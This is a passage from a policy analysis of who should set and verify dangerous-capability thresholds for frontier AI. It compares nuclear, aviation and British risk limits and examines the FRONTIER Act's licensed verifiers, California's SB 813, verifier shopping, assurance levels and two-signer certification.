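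Political pressure is harder to answer, because governments are also customers. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US military. Their contract restricted the use of Anthropic's Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The Department of War wanted looser terms, and Anthropic largely kept both restrictions. The department then designated Claude a supply chain risk, which barred its contractors from using the model, though the scope of the ban was still unclear. Ball's interviewer, Yascha Mounk, noted that the government usually reserves that designation for companies like China's Huawei.

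The dispute Ball describes illustrates how a government could misuse a capability threshold, although the dispute did not concern one and Ball's is only one account of it. Officials could find that a disliked company's model had crossed the threshold, or overlook the same ability in a model the military wanted to buy. An agency would need protection from ministers and presidents as well as from developers.

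US officials can punish an AI company without publishing their reasons. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticises the government for imposing export controls on a leading AI company with little justification, and for not saying which agency judges whether companies have kept their commitments or what counts as a breach.

This is a strong argument against open-ended government power, but it also supports a published limit. If a statute states the harm that matters and requires the agency to give reasons, a developer can argue in court that its model is below the limit. A developer has much less to argue with under a statute that only gives officials power over "unsafe" models.

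Critics also warn that government rules go out of date and that officials lack expertise. Both objections apply more to tests than to limits on harm. A new model may make a biology test useless within months, but it does not change how many deaths people are willing to accept. Limited expertise matters most when an agency has to check a developer's estimate. Koessler and colleagues expect that an agency may have to produce its own estimates, which would take many skilled staff.

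### How nuclear regulators set safety goals

Other industries have defined "safe enough" with a number, and in the best-known cases a public authority chose it. In the 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for nuclear power plants after consulting the public. One goal was that a person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 per cent of their risk of death from all other accidents. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year.

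The Commission also compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor for generating electricity. It uses the goals chiefly to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements, rather than simply approving or rejecting each plant by comparing it with the number. Koessler and colleagues cite this as a precedent for using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

Death records gave the Commission a firm basis for comparison. Engineers estimate a plant's risk with fault trees, which trace a disaster back to the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which follow an initial failure forward to its possible results. They can count how often pumps, valves and generators fail and put those rates into the trees. The estimates for a whole plant are still uncertain, but many of the inputs come from experience.

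For AI, analysts have the death records but lack most of the failure rates that maintenance records provide for equipment such as pumps. A developer can count how often its filters stop a simulated attacker, but a real attacker who fails will try something else, so the count may not predict how often the filters will fail in use. Analysts also have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, which has no equivalent for a pump.

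The nuclear example also shows how long an agency may need to learn. Schuett and colleagues describe how American regulators began with detailed rules for plants, failed to prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and moved towards broader principles from the 1990s. The government initially knew more about nuclear technology than industry did, because the military had developed it, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

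### One in a billion per flight-hour

In American aviation, a system failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The Federal Aviation Administration published this figure in 1988 guidance. Ziosi and colleagues emphasise that the agency, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

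The usual derivation starts with accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Engineers assumed that about 100 different system failures could be catastrophic. Dividing the risk equally among them gives one per billion hours for each. Most of these figures came from the records, but 100 was a convenient round number, and regulators still had to decide that new aircraft should be no worse than old ones.

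Nobody can check the result by waiting for accidents. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below one in a billion per hour would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, by the formula used for repeated tests of AI models. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If a critical function has two independent systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can test each system, and airlines report faults in service. The result depends on the assumptions behind the calculation, and manufacturers have sometimes got these badly wrong when regulators let them do much of the certification themselves.

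AI developers cannot multiply probabilities this way with much confidence, because their safeguards are often not independent. A cleverly worded request that gets past one filter may also get past the next, and an attacker who finds it can use it against every copy of the model or share it online. AI also has no good equivalent of flight-hours, because a million harmless conversations reveal little about a rare user who is trying to build a weapon.

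Aviation's system for reporting faults would be easier to copy. Ziosi and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports. SB 53 now requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California. A few years of consistent reports of incidents and near misses could make at least some risk estimates less speculative.

### Britain's two limits

British law instead combines an open standard with numbers. Under a principle that grew out of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, companies must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company can normally refuse a further safeguard only if its cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

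For nuclear plants, the regulator treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator has to show that it has done what is reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people living near a plant each face a one in 100,000 chance each year of being killed by it. Over 40 years, the plant would cause 0.4 deaths on average. A safeguard that halves the risk would prevent 0.2 deaths, worth £400,000 if the regulator values a life at £2 million. If the regulator treats a cost of more than ten times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the operator must install the safeguard if it costs £1 million but not if it costs £100 million.

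The company usually makes this argument first because it knows its own plant, but the regulator can reject the argument. When the Health and Safety Executive set the limits, it reviewed the risks that people accept in ordinary life, such as driving. It could make those comparisons because there were records of deaths on roads and at work. Critics call the ALARP test vague and argue that it can discourage innovation or make people too cautious.

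The test would be difficult to apply to AI in this form because a developer knows what a filter costs, but nobody can say with confidence whether it prevents 0.2 deaths or 2,000. Its structure is still useful. A law could state a level of risk that no benefit would justify and require developers to reduce any smaller risk as far as reasonably practicable. This would limit what "reasonable" could mean, whereas current AI laws use words like "adequate" and "material" without numerical limits.

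### Why AI cannot simply copy a number

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have borrowed their limits from other industries or countries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. Regulators agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, a 100,000-fold difference.

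Some regulators are especially strict about large disasters. The Dutch limit for a nuclear accident that kills ten people is a yearly probability of one in 100,000. For each tenfold increase in deaths, the allowed probability falls a hundredfold, so the limit for 1,000 deaths is one in a billion. For an epidemic that killed a million people, the same formula would give one in a quadrillion. Nobody can estimate a risk from AI that precisely, so copying the formula would in practice ban any model with a conceivable role in such an epidemic.

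Regulators also have to weigh benefits. Shipping regulators measured economic benefit by company revenue. They worked out how much benefit should accompany each expected death by studying aviation, which had good statistics. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI. If a model helped scientists find a cheap malaria drug, most of the benefit would go to people who never paid the developer.

A limit must also specify what it covers. If each model may add a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and companies release 20 such models, the combined chance could be one in 5,000 even though every developer stayed within its limit. American regulators faced a similar problem with rocket launches. They had separate limits for flying debris, toxic gas and blast pressure, and later replaced them with one limit for all three.

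Only a body that can see the whole industry can control the combined risk from all models. This is a strong reason to prefer an agency over developers and over competing verifiers that each see only their own clients' models.

### Dividing the five decisions

No candidate is best at everything, but they can divide the work. Schuett and colleagues propose that legislatures set requirements, which regulators and then standards bodies make more specific. How much each body specifies would depend on who has the knowledge, who can update the requirement and whose interests are closest to the public's. Applied to the five decisions that make up a dangerous-capability threshold, this approach suggests the following division.

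| Decision | Who should make it | What others should contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **How much harm is too much?** | The legislature sets an outer limit, and an agency turns it into a working figure after public deliberation | Developers and critics provide evidence on costs and benefits |
| **What ability would cause it?** | The agency | Developers provide test results, and intelligence services estimate the number of attackers |
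| **Which test measures it?** | A standards body or public technical institute, with the agency's approval | Developers and verifiers propose better tests |
| **Has this model crossed the line?** | An outside evaluator with deep access, if the developer wants to show that it has not | The developer runs its own tests and reports warning signs at once |
| **What follows?** | The agency sets minimum safeguards and decides whether they are sufficient | The developer designs the safeguards and can stop at any time |

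A developer has little reason to invent a finding of danger, so under this division it acts on such a finding at once. Only a finding that the model is below the threshold needs an outside check.

Private verifiers could do that check well. They may hire specialists faster than a government can. Competition could lead them to develop better tests, but it could also lead them to offer developers easier approval, so someone else should set the limit they apply. Any law that gave them more power would have to address licensing and the constitutional limits on handing public decisions to private bodies.

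Dividing the work could also let each party blame another after an attack. The agency might fault the test, the standards body might fault the evaluator, and the evaluator might claim that the developer had withheld evidence. Naming who decides at each stage and publishing their reasons would make it harder to shift blame. The agency should also have the power to reopen an earlier decision when new evidence casts doubt on it.

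If there is no competent agency, a legislature can still improve on a standard left entirely open. California has already defined how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophe. It could add an upper limit on the probability and require developers to show their calculations, even if the estimates span a wide range. A developer whose range extended above the limit would then have to explain why it was going ahead.

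Emergency powers need the same clarity. Frazier warns that proposals for AI "kill switches" don't make clear who can order a shutdown, what it would turn off, and when it would be justified. An official may have to act within hours, before anyone can finish a risk estimate. A legislature can decide in advance what evidence justifies a temporary halt, how long it can last without review, and who must approve an extension.

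## How would licensed outside verifiers apply a standard that the law leaves open?

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would have private organisations judge whether the largest AI developers keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The government would license these independent verification organizations (IVOs), but the bill defines "acceptable" only in general terms. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a full House vote in December.

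### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three coverage thresholds, and the duties accumulate as a developer grows.

| | Coverage threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model it releases, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
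| **Large frontier developer** | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, register with the government, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
| **Very large frontier developer** | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed IVO to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

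The heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A company that had spent $20 billion on a powerful model but earned almost nothing would have to report incidents, but would not need a framework, auditor or verifier. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

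Developers would still choose their own capability thresholds, as they do in California, but the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, including requirements for how developers identify their thresholds. That could let the Under Secretary do what no California official can, such as require every biological threshold to be no higher than a certain level of help to novices.

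The bill mostly copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but adds helping someone develop or release a "cyber weapon". It could therefore cover a cyberattack that a criminal directed with a model's help, which California's law would probably exclude.

### The yearly compliance audit

Each year, a large developer would hire an outside auditor to check whether it had "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor would need technical expertise in frontier model safety but would not need a licence. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result.

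The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted documents, although the developer could require it to work on site and restrict its notes. Its report would explain any important departures from the framework and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The lead auditor would sign to certify the results, and the developer would have 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

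A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so a 30-day breach could cost up to $30 million.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 made it the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with frontier AI safeguards, and the audits begin in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the law.

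Like any compliance audits, the Illinois ones will show whether developers keep their promises but not whether the promises are good enough.

### The adequacy assessment

The federal bill would have IVOs make that judgment for very large developers. An IVO would continually assess a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including for models the developer uses only in-house. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to withhold bad news.

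Suppose that on 1 March a developer receives a report that its biological safeguards are too weak. By 15 March, the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do about the report's recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. By 31 March, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

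The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. If new evidence undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report. A certificate would therefore be less likely to stay in use after a model changed.

The bill requires the IVO's lead partner to sign both the main report and a later opinion on the developer's corrective steps. By signing the report, the partner certifies that it is accurate and leaves out nothing important, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the IVO followed the regulations. A partner could truthfully certify all of this even if the report found the developer's safeguards dangerously weak. The later opinion contains the judgment about whether the risk is acceptable.

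### How a verifier would apply "outweigh"

The IVO judges against a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and size of both. The bill does not specify how to measure the benefits or the risk.

Consider an invented model with expected benefits of $20 billion. The main danger is that it could help someone carry out a biological attack that kills 10,000 people. If a verifier values each life at $13 million, close to the figure that US health and transport agencies have used to evaluate safety rules, the loss would be $130 billion. The verifier multiplies that loss by the probability that the model leads to the attack:

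- At a probability of 5 per cent, the expected loss is $6.5 billion, so the benefits outweigh the risk and the model passes.
- At 20 per cent, the expected loss is $26 billion and the model fails.

The result changes at about 15 per cent, where the expected loss equals the benefits. Two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite results, because expert estimates of this kind of risk can differ by far more than a factor of four.

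Verifiers could also agree on the risk but disagree about the benefits. If rival models already provide three-quarters of the benefits, a verifier might count only the remaining $5 billion. The model would then fail even at a probability of 5 per cent. The developer would supply much of the evidence on benefits, such as sales forecasts, and would have a reason to be optimistic.

More seriously, a model with $200 billion in benefits would pass under this wording even if the attack were certain, because the benefits would exceed the $130 billion in harm. A verifier or court might refuse to read the bill so literally, but the definition doesn't set a level of risk that no benefit can justify. British regulators do set such a level for nuclear plants.

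The definition also doesn't clearly require cheap improvements to a model that already passes. In the example, a $50 million filter that cut the probability from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would prevent $5.2 billion in expected losses, but the model passes without it. The British principle that companies must keep risk as low as reasonably practicable would almost certainly require the developer to install the filter.

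The Under Secretary could remove some of this uncertainty through the regulations that the bill requires on the minimum content of assessments. These could require every IVO to use the same value for a life, the same estimate of how many people attempt biological attacks, and the same rule for choosing a figure from a wide range. Those choices would largely determine how much harm is acceptable, and the Under Secretary would have to invite public comment before making them. A fixed upper limit on risk would be harder to impose by regulation, because a developer could argue in court that Congress had chosen to weigh benefits against risks instead.

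### Getting and losing a licence

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan that sets out its tests, methods, staff qualifications and subcontractors, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the standard. No verifier could ensure this, because a developer could ignore its recommendations.

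The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if an IVO's plan was misleading, its methods became obsolete, it lost its independence, or it departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer had not carried out.

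That exception is fair to a verifier whose warnings a developer ignored. It also gives verifiers a reason to list every weakness they can think of and recommend a correction for each. A long list would help protect their licence but could make it harder for the developer and the government to see which problems matter most.

Catastrophes are rare, so they would provide little evidence about which verifiers are good. Suppose a verifier puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent when it is really 20 per cent. There is an 80 per cent chance that no attack happens and the mistake goes unnoticed. Even if the verifier made the same mistake with five separate models, there would be about a one in three chance (0.8^5) that none of them led to an attack. The Under Secretary would therefore need to check the verifier's reasoning, for example by having another IVO repeat its tests.

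A licensed IVO would rarely lose money for a mistake, because the bill would protect it from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The exception would be if someone died or was seriously injured and there was clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused the harm. The threat of losing its licence therefore matters more than it would if victims could easily sue.

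### How California's SB 813 approached licensing

California worked on a similar idea earlier in SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 together with AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version of SB 813, which legislators had more than a year to amend before it became law.

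That version would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers for three years at a time. It left the standard at least as open as the federal bill does. An applicant needed a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", and the attorney general could accept or reject the plan but not change it. Each certifier would therefore have defined "acceptable" for itself. The committee also noted that a certifier whose plan covered one part of the AI market could certify models in any other.

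The bill would have required the attorney general to assess whether applicants were independent of the AI industry, but it set no test for independence. Applicants would have audited themselves, including their funding and board membership. The federal bill also requires self-audits, but it orders the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure.

Certification under the California version was voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits. The federal bill would require very large developers to hire an IVO.

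The attorney general could also have revoked a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm. Such harm is easier to establish than a failure to achieve "acceptable" risk, but this rule allows action only after people have been hurt, and a careful certifier could lose its designation through bad luck.

### What would happen to a model that fails

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act does not require a developer to stop selling a model that fails its adequacy assessment. The developer must hire the IVO, give it access, respond to its report and publish the results, and it can owe up to $1 million a day if it does not. But the bill sets no penalty for having inadequate safeguards or for rejecting the IVO's recommendations.

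In the earlier example, the developer could write on 15 March that it disagreed with the report and planned no changes. The IVO would then write that the response was inadequate, and the developer would send that opinion to the Under Secretary and keep selling the model. Customers and investors might object, but no official could order a correction solely because the model had failed. The Under Secretary might try to add that power by regulation, since the bill calls for licensing rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". But that phrase appears next to the loss of a licence, so it may apply only to verifiers.

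The government's main power applies to more urgent dangers. If an IVO determines that a model fails the standard in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending". A verifier that expected an attack within weeks would clearly have to refer the matter, but one that saw a 20 per cent chance of an attack over the next three years might fail the model and still decide that the risk was not imminent. The 72 hours start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so a verifier that was still investigating would not yet have to report.

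The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, but does not have to. The power covers all frontier developers, including those too small to need an IVO. An order based on a preliminary judgment can last up to 45 days, and the developer can ask for a hearing at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make a new finding each time to renew it. A company that disobeys can owe $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

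This procedure resolves most of the questions Frazier raised about AI kill switches. It would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would reduce the danger that officials use safety as a pretext to punish a company they dislike.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies correct weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This would be an important improvement because a developer can usually add a filter or delay a release easily early on, while an emergency order months later might come after criminals had already used the model.

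### The case for a market in verification

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He proposes that the government set one public standard and let licensed verifiers compete to develop better ways of checking whether it is met. If one verifier found that further training revealed a dangerous ability that ordinary prompts had missed, the others could adopt the method without waiting for a new regulation. The government could revoke the licences of verifiers whose methods fell behind.

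Fathom has an interest in the result. It sponsored SB 813, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee reported in 2025 that Fathom hoped to become a certifier. Fathom's argument about testing methods is still good, because a single government laboratory could overlook a weakness that one of several competing teams would find.

The argument is less convincing for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Verifiers can learn from one another that a biology test is too easy, but they cannot learn by competing how many expected deaths the public should accept in return for a better model. If verifiers answer that question differently, developers can choose the answer they prefer.

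### Choosing a lenient verifier

Developers could weaken the system by shopping for a lenient verifier, even if every verifier was honest. Suppose four IVOs examine the invented $20 billion model and put the chance of an attack at 5, 12, 20 and 27 per cent. Their average is 16 per cent, which gives an expected loss of $20.8 billion, so the model should narrowly fail. But a developer that knew the verifiers' reputations could hire the one most likely to say 5 per cent.

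The bill does not stop a developer from changing IVOs after a bad report. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the findings, but the bill does not specify whether the developer would choose who carried it out. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to keep developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditors. An agency could also assign verifiers to developers, an approach that researchers have tested with pollution auditors in India.

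The problem is worse because the companies being assessed would pay the verifiers. If five companies needed an IVO and one verifier served them all, each would provide about a fifth of its income from this work. A verifier with a single client would depend on that client for all of it. The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, yet the industry would be their main source of income. The rule against making payment depend on the result appears only in the section on compliance audits, so the Under Secretary would have to add a similar rule for adequacy assessments. Even with that rule, a verifier would still have reason to avoid a harsh report, because it could lose the next contract.

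A government fund could collect fees from all very large developers and pay the verifiers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative payment models, and they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at their two highest levels of assurance.

### Too few verifiers

Competition also depends on having enough qualified verifiers. In 2025, Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations had the expertise to become certifiers in California. The federal bill would let an IVO hire specialists, such as biosafety experts, while remaining responsible for their work. This would help small organisations qualify, but several IVOs might rely on the same few experts.

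A shortage would also make licences harder to revoke. If three IVOs served the whole industry and the Under Secretary revoked one's licence, its clients would have to turn to the other two, which might have no free staff. Officials might tolerate poor work to avoid leaving a major developer without a verifier.

The requirement to hire an IVO would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take a client. If no organisation qualified, or if an administration opposed to regulation was slow to approve any, the requirement would not take effect. The bill provides little money for the new office, and the registration fees it authorises may cover only the cost of the register. It requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

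### How deeply the verifier would look

An IVO's opinion could rest on a few weeks of remote testing or on years of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much this difference matters. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very rough.

| | Work involved | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Weeks or a few months of remote testing of one system, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, and deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
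| **AAL-2** | Months of work with internal records, interviews and closer access to several systems | Careless safety work, selective reporting of results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3** | Years of monitoring with full access to all models | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, compromised monitoring and tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
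| **AAL-4** | Continuous checks by independent teams, with surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible that year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Many of the researchers worked for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, so they too may benefit from a larger market.

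The FRONTIER Act does not specify an assurance level. It gives IVOs access to unredacted records, staff and systems, which would allow work well beyond AAL-1. But the bill requires only that a report describe its methods and their limits, so an IVO could rely on brief tests unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements were stricter. Top-tier developers could afford deeper assessments. An assessment costing $5 million a year would total $15 million over three years, or 0.15 per cent of the $10 billion that a developer must spend in that time to fall into the top tier.

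At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That finding is useful, but it does not give a verifier the probability needed to decide whether benefits outweigh risks. The verifier would also have to estimate how likely the tests were to have missed something and how often the developer's safeguards would fail. Even an AAL-4 audit would not measure how many people might attempt an attack, so a verifier, like a developer, would need help from the intelligence services.

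### Constitutional limits on private verifiers

US law limits the public power Congress can give to private organisations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

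In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court similarly upheld an arrangement in which a private non-profit estimated how much money a telephone and internet subsidy fund would need, but the Federal Communications Commission made the final decision. Private bodies can therefore advise the government and do much of the detailed work if a public authority keeps control.

A dispute over horse racing shows what that control may require. Congress had let a private authority write national safety and anti-doping rules, and the Federal Trade Commission could do little more than check that the rules were consistent with the statute. A federal appeals court struck down the arrangement in 2022. Congress then gave the Commission the power to change the rules, and another appeals court upheld the revised law in 2023. Courts have since disagreed about the private authority's enforcement powers.

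The FRONTIER Act would probably survive a challenge of this kind. The Under Secretary would approve each verifier's methods and could set minimum requirements, and only the Secretary could restrict a model. A verifier's unfavourable opinion would not bind the developer, which weakens the bill as regulation but protects it in court.

The constitutional risk would be greater if Congress made an IVO's approval a condition of release, because a private organisation would then decide whether a company could sell its product, under a standard as open as "outweigh". Congress could reduce the risk by defining the standard more precisely and by letting the Under Secretary overturn the IVO's decision. A developer that was refused approval could then appeal to the Under Secretary, and afterwards to a court. State legislatures have to consider their own constitutions' limits on delegation as well as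 federal due process guarantees.

### Proposed changes in Congress

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of revisions that would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast. An IVO's finding could then lead to a binding order long before a catastrophe was imminent. An official would still make the final decision, so this approach would carry less constitutional risk than giving IVOs a veto.

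The outline would also change the bill's effect on state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Saxena reported that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The outline would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This would matter most if the federal verification system started late, because Illinois could go ahead with its audits in 2028.

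Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then must start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

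Legislators will also have other proposals to consider. Anthropic drafted a bill in October 2026, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has called for government review. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would require AI companies to obtain federal charters and renew them every ten years. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release.

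If the government did the testing, the developers being tested would not pay the testers, and the constitutional limits on private power would not apply. The testers would still need a more precise standard than "outweigh" to treat all developers alike, and the government would have to compete with developers and private verifiers for scarce specialists.

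## Does a second signature make a certificate more reliable?

A second signature makes a certificate more reliable only if the second signer would notice problems that the first one missed. Two people who read the same summary, trust the same colleague or make the same assumptions will often miss the same things.

Suppose each signer has a probability p of missing a serious problem. Their errors may also be correlated, so that when one misses a problem, the other is more likely to miss it too. If r is the correlation, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (they always make the same mistakes), the chance that both miss the problem is

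p² + r × p(1 − p)

The chance that two signers both miss a problem is the chance they would both miss it if their errors were unrelated, plus the extra chance that comes from the errors they share.

| Correlation (r) | Both miss, if each misses 20% of problems | Both miss, if each misses 45% |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 4% | 20% |
| **0.5** | 12% | 33% |
| **1** | 20% | 45% |

With a correlation of 0.5 between the signers' misses, a second signer cuts the share of missed problems from 20 to 12 per cent. The gain is limited because the second signer has a 60 per cent chance of missing any problem the first has missed.

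The right-hand column shows what could happen if each signer takes less care because the other is there. The first may expect the second to catch mistakes, while the second may assume the first has done the work. If this raises each signer's chance of missing a problem from 20 to 45 per cent, two signers who miss problems independently do no better than one careful signer. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they do considerably worse.

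Requiring two signatures also blocks more safe models. If each signer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe models, and their errors are independent, 19 per cent of safe models fail to get both signatures.

The formula assumes that the signers' question has a right answer. If the law requires them to judge whether a risk is "acceptable" or "substantial" without defining the word, they may agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer. British abortion law has relied on pairs of doctors to certify judgments using undefined terms like these since the 1960s.

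### Two doctors and an undefined standard

In England and Wales, a doctor who ends a pregnancy commits a crime under an 1861 law unless the abortion meets the conditions of the Abortion Act 1967. Section 1 of the Act requires two doctors to be "of the opinion, formed in good faith" that at least one of four grounds applies. In an emergency, one doctor's opinion is enough.

Most abortions rely on the ground that, up to 24 weeks, continuing the pregnancy would put the physical or mental health of the woman or her existing children at greater risk than ending it. Another ground, which has no time limit, is a "substantial risk" that the child would be "seriously handicapped", two terms that Parliament did not define.

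Guidance from the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG), quoted at length in *R (Crowter and Ors) v SSHSC* (Singh and Lieven, 2021), fills part of the gap. Under the guidance, doctors should consider whether effective treatment exists, how much the child would suffer and whether they could live independently as an adult. It gives no minimum percentage for the risk and no list of conditions, partly because doctors often cannot predict how serious an abnormality will be.

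The claimants in *Crowter and Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*, who included a woman with Down's syndrome, argued that the ground was incompatible with human rights law. They lost, and the Court of Appeal dismissed their appeal in 2022.

The RCOG guidance also distinguishes two mistakes. A doctor might believe the risk of an abnormality is 50 per cent when it is 25 per cent, or might know it is 25 per cent and wrongly consider that "substantial". The guidance cites a commentator who thinks good faith would protect a doctor who made the first mistake, but not one who made the second, if a court took a different view of what "substantial" means.

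A second doctor can correct a wrong number by checking the test results, but can only add another opinion if the dispute is about the word used on the certificate.

Prosecutors faced this problem after an abortion of a fetus with a cleft palate. A Church of England curate challenged the failure to prosecute in court, and the police agreed to reinvestigate. The chief crown prosecutor for West Mercia then decided not to charge the two doctors, because the evidence showed they had formed their opinion in good faith. The decision did not settle whether a cleft palate is a serious handicap.

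Judges have also been reluctant to review doctors' opinions. In *Paton v British Pregnancy Advisory Service Trustees*, a late-1970s case in which a husband tried to prevent an abortion, Sir George Baker thought it would be "quite impossible" for the courts to supervise how the Act operated. Two doctors had given a certificate, and nobody in the case alleged a criminal abortion.

A certificate of this kind is evidence of what two people honestly believed. Suppose an AI law asked two experts for a good-faith opinion that a model's risk was "acceptable". To punish them after a disaster, a prosecutor would have to show that they didn't believe what they signed, which is much harder than showing that the risk was too high. Signing would give the experts a lot of procedural protection, even if it gave the public little assurance about the risk itself.

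### Forms signed in advance

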